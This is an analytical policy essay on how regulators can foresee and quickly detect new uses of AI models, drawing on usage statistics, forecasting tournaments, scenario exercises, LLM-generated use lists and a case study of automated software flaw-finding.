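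The privacy objection is still serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would say less if they knew that a government had any part in the analysis. A law could forbid the agency to pass information to the police or tax authorities, but a later government could change the law, so it is safer if the conversations never leave the company.

More detailed statistics, such as weekly figures for each industry in each region, are also either less private or less accurate. Under OpenAI's method, the noise needed for a given level of privacy grows with the square root of the number of sets of statistics that one message can affect. If an agency asked for 84 sets instead of 21, the noise in every count would double.

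Developers would object that figures by industry show competitors where a developer is gaining customers. Publishing only combined totals doesn't fully solve this, because if two companies serve nearly the whole market, each can subtract its own figure to estimate the other's. Delaying publication and using broad categories would help. The objection is weaker for the kinds of data companies already release voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, announced figures on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

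Broad categories would still miss new uses, which governments most need to hear about and forecasters could build on. An agency could also ask each developer for a confidential list of the fastest-growing groups of conversations, however small. A use that rose from 50 to 500 conversations in a sample of a million would still be only 0.05% of the total, too small a share to appear in any table of leading uses. But if those conversations were about refusing insurance claims, the insurance regulator would want to know.

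## Forecasting uses before they appear

Usage data only covers uses that already exist. To anticipate new ones, an authority has to start with what models can do and work out how people are likely to use those capabilities.

A capability becomes a use when five conditions hold. The model must do the task reliably enough and cost less than the current method. The law and the developer's rules must permit the use, the use must fit into existing work, and somebody must want the result.

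How reliable a model must be depends on the task. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the performance a task needs with what a model can realistically deliver, so that design teams can drop bad ideas early. The method deliberately leaves out misuse, where the required reliability can be very low. For example, a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages may be satisfied if 10 of them succeed.

Reliability and cost are linked, because somebody has to pay for the errors. Suppose running the model on one file costs m, having a person check the result costs c, and a share e of files still contains an error that costs L. Switching to the model saves money if

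m + c + eL < h,

where h is the full cost of the present method, including its own errors. In an invented example, m is $2, c is $6 and the contradiction-finding model goes wrong in 4% of files. An insurer loses $200 per error, so each file costs $16, well below the $40 it pays now. A defence lawyer loses $5,000 per error, so each file costs $208, and the lawyer keeps a method that costs $100. If a new version cuts the error rate to 1%, the lawyer's cost falls to $58 and a second use becomes worthwhile.

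A use can begin only when all five conditions are met, so an authority learns most by watching those that are still missing.

### Signs that a use is approaching

| Condition | Possible early sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Test results on whole jobs; less human checking in pilots | Real files may be messier than test files |
| Cost | A falling price per finished task, checking included | Credits and discounts can end |
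| Permission | A change in a usage policy; new guidance from a regulator | Some customers ignore the rules |
| Fit with existing work | Job advertisements for people to supervise the model; links to software the industry already uses | Firms advertise jobs they never fill |
| Demand | Pilot customers; public tenders that describe the task | Many pilots lead nowhere |

Most of these signs can be seen from outside the developer, so an authority can collect them without special powers. An insurance regulator might notice three insurers advertising for "AI claims reviewers" in the same month and ask them why.

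Internal uses leave fewer traces, but they can show up in a shift of compute towards research or in staff surveys. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by a group that forecasts AI progress, notes that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. One of the forecasters, however, put the true speed-up at 2 times after weighing lower estimates, including one study's range of 1.04 to 1.2. A rise that steep is worth investigating even if the exact figures are uncertain.

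Company filings are a poor guide to uses that harm other people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors beforehand. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and the gap seemed to close only where someone could hold the company to account. Filings would probably not mention harm to refused claimants who have little money for lawyers.

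### Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities or estimates. The organisers combine these, often by taking the median, and score them once the outcome is known. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI. It also warns that the choice of experts and the wording of questions can skew expert surveys.

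The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions about 2025 from 421 people who answered a public survey. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

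The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Forecasts from two of its surveys, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, can already be compared with events.

| Question | Asked | Forecast | Outcome |
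|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters); 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2025 | Same | 40% | 40.7% |
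| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | Same | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

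Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. Some of the misses are less dramatic than they look. For example, a reader of the LiveCodeBench forecast pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a model could reach 33% by solving five.

Officials who see only the panel's medians also miss how widely the experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across all the panel's early questions to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. One of the panel's surveys, in August and September 2025, drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

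The revenue forecast is the most relevant to uses, because revenue depends on what customers do. It was also among the least accurate. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the trend rule. So for a quantity with a history, such as a price or a test score, an official who extends the past trend may do about as well as a panel of forecasters. A use that nobody has started has no trend to extend, so a panel's written reasons may be more useful than its numerical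 forecasts.

#### Getting the question right

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't count because both models had already been released. It would have counted if an official had asked the broader question of when a government would first interrupt access to a leading model.

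Some experts expected an early restriction because they took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Both interpretations were reasonable in early June.

Forecasts can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first account of LEAP after critics noticed that one question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later say, which is different from estimating the probability that the event itself will happen. Discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

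Conditional questions are especially useful to governments because the answers link a warning sign to its consequences. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 biology experts and 22 superforecasters considered what would happen if AI matched expert teams on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. A health ministry could decide in advance what it would do if a model reached that level. The same method would work for insurance. Forecasters could estimate how many insurers would use a model for refusals within a year if its error rate fell below 1%.

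Language models can also make forecasts. They trailed professional forecasters in each of four quarterly tournaments up to mid-2025, although one gap was not statistically significant, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Professionals won again in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Models are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions, more than any human panel would agree to answer. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) warns that they replace the scattered errors of individuals with systematic ones. Agencies that consult the same model may therefore all miss the same use.

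### Scenarios, scans and exercises

Scenario writing is meant to widen the range of possibilities people consider. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents to write stories of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news environment. The writers were news consumers, technology developers or content creators. They first read a short introduction to what the technology can and can't do, then invented a setting, characters and a plot. The best tenth earned a £2 bonus. The researchers analysed 119 responses and sorted the harms into themes.

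Kieslich and colleagues say they aim for plausible stories, not predictions, so nobody can score the method's accuracy. Its value comes from who takes part. A claims handler asked to write about next year's work might immediately describe the refusal tool, which a panel of computer scientists might never think of.

A related method helps compare policies. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a language model to write a scenario and then rewrite it as if a particular rule were in force. People rated both versions for severity, plausibility, the size of the impact and the effect on vulnerable groups. The ratings reflect what readers think the rule would achieve, which may differ from its actual effect.

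In horizon scanning, government staff regularly collect early signs from research, start-ups, patents and the press, sort them by likely importance, and pass them to the ministries concerned. Some organisations combine scanning with forecasts. The American research centre CSET began Foretell, a crowd-forecasting pilot for policymakers, by developing three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, alongside work by the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. A ministry can check its plans against each of these scenarios, but the scenarios give little indication of which products people will build.

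Simulation exercises mainly help governments prepare to respond. Organisers give officials invented news in stages, ask what they would do, and note who lacked information or authority. If the Australian government had sent Services Australia an invented warning about an AI agent in early 2026, staff would probably have discovered, several months before OpenAI's real warning arrived, that such messages went to an inbox they checked once a day.

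### Using language models to list possible uses

Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, tested whether a model could list the uses of facial recognition, in roughly these steps:

1. They collected 46 areas of life, such as education and border control, from the EU AI Act and a discussion group.
2. They asked GPT-4 to describe each use by its area, its purpose, the capability it needs, who runs it and whom it affects.
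3. The model marked each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and sorted it into the AI Act's risk categories.
4. A program compared the list with 3 million research papers to find uses that researchers had overlooked.

GPT-4 listed 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely. The list covered 72 of the 75 uses that the researchers had separately found in 97 academic articles. Sixteen of the listed uses, including identifying illegal loggers and checking the identities of asylum seekers, appeared in none of the 3 million papers.

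The 96% coverage is encouraging, but Herdel and colleagues counted a match even when one description was much more general than the other, and they consider a complete list practically unattainable. About 70% of the realistic uses already existed. The list could still help a government, since 25 developers and compliance experts said they rarely came across about half of the uses on it. The participants also judged how likely people were to adopt each use, but their opinions are not evidence that anyone later adopted it.

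More recent work also produces long lists with few surprises. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes 8,356 machine-written risk scenarios for AI agents at work. Forty-five workers rated a sample of 450, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility but only 3.0 for originality. Other tools begin with past events. Farsight, described in *RiskLens* (2026), finds reports of earlier incidents involving products like the one a developer is building.

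An insurance regulator could make such a list in an afternoon, then spend most of its effort shortening it. Staff would check each use against the five conditions, drop uses that fail several, and assign someone to watch for the missing condition in the rest.

### Who saw automated flaw-finding coming

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made it clear that AI could find serious software flaws at scale. There had been several earlier public signs of this. The best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. DARPA's contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws ended in August 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI rated one of its models High in cybersecurity capability for the first time, and Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real operations.

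The other four conditions were largely in place. Software companies already paid outsiders to find flaws and had procedures for repairing them. They could legally search their own code, and skilled people were expensive. The main thing missing was reliability, so an official who had worked through the conditions in January could have concluded that companies would start using a good enough model within weeks.

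Some forecasts came close. Loris Degioanni, of the security company Sysdig, expected AI agents to become a standard way for defenders to handle vulnerabilities, according to BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026*. In CRN's *Top 6 Cybersecurity And AI Predictions For 2026* (2026), Adam Meyers predicted a surge in "AI-generated vulnerabilities", which was right if Meyers meant flaws that AI finds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that military and intelligence agencies would have AI identify vulnerabilities by itself. The task was right, but Anthropic's first outside users were mainly technology and security firms.

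Forecasters in the 2025 survey correctly predicted the direction of change but misjudged its speed. Some who explained their low Cybench forecasts assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. This assumption about disclosure made their capability forecasts less accurate.

Other evidence gave reasonable grounds to doubt that finding software flaws would become a major use of AI. In Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2026), the security company's product chief, Eric Doerr, wrote that AI "might even find a new zero day or two" but would not invent new kinds of attack. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Doerr may still be right about new kinds of attack, since a model can find enormous numbers of flaws of old kinds. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* described AI's role in defence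 as detecting and sorting attacks and analysing logs. A set of six predictions that GovTech reproduced mentioned AI agents in attack and defence, quantum computers, deepfakes and connected devices, but not flaw-finding. Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview had almost always failed to exploit flaws in Firefox.

Rising scores were not a clear guide either. In 2025, the best result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, a slightly larger increase than on Cybench. An official who treated every steep rise as a warning would have had to prepare for at least two new uses and could not have told from the scores which would matter first.

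Some preparation began as early as January, when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together people from government, industry and universities to identify ways to reduce cyber risks from AI. But the main American measures, including the clearinghouse for software flaws, came only with the executive order in June. The government wouldn't have needed a precise forecast to set up the clearinghouse sooner, because a clearinghouse would have been useful whether AI found 200 flaws or 10,000, and whether attackers or defenders found them.

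### Anticipation or fast response

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* for acting before the signs are clear. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help build other models that could. Governments may one day want to stop the development of such models, but by then they may have lost the means.

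The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so governments could in principle find and monitor the training sites, but the finished model can run on a few chips. Once the model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted, and if the weights become public, it may be impossible to restrain its use.

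Better methods also reduce the compute that training needs. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 1,000 times as much compute as someone could gather unnoticed. That margin would last a little over six years at the slow rate and about 20 months at the fast rate. Nobody knows which rate applies, and nobody knows what a model will be capable of until its developer trains it, so governments may pass the point of no return before they recognise it.

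Barnett therefore wants governments to track capabilities now. At a minimum, developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments could add outside audits, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors. Governments would also track chips and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk, which weakens any plan to act when a model reaches a certain score.

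The opposing view is that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, so authorities should spend their money on noticing new uses quickly and responding well. The number of possible uses supports this view. If each of the 46 areas in *ExploreGen* had ten purposes, five kinds of operator and five groups of people affected, one capability would have 11,500 possible uses. Most would never happen, and an agency that prepared for all of them would have little money left to respond to those that did.

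The two views disagree less than they seem to, because Barnett wants governments to foresee a few dangerous capabilities, not thousands of uses. Which approach suits a particular case depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose a use causes r cases of harm a day, an authority needs d days to notice and another s days to stop it. The total is

r(d + s).

If insurers wrongly refuse 20 claims a day, and the regulator takes 90 days to notice and 30 to act, 2,400 people are affected. Noticing after 30 days would halve that number. The regulator could also order the insurers to reopen the claims, but some people would already have gone without treatment. Fast detection is therefore worthwhile in this case, and a perfect forecast would be useful but not necessary.

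Nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous open-weight model, so s may have no end. Detecting the problem on the first day would help people defend themselves but wouldn't remove the model. Barnett is right that governments have to act before such a release, even on uncertain evidence. But a restriction based on a false alarm could deprive people of a useful model for years.

Detecting a use quickly also requires some anticipation. A company that searches its logs for a rare use has to know what to look for, and even a rough list of possible uses supplies search terms. A regulator can prepare much of its response without guessing the use. It can arrange who receives warnings at night, which records it may demand, and who can order a company to stop. The insurance regulator could add one question about AI to the form on which insurers already report refused claims, and update the question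 when the list of likely uses changes.
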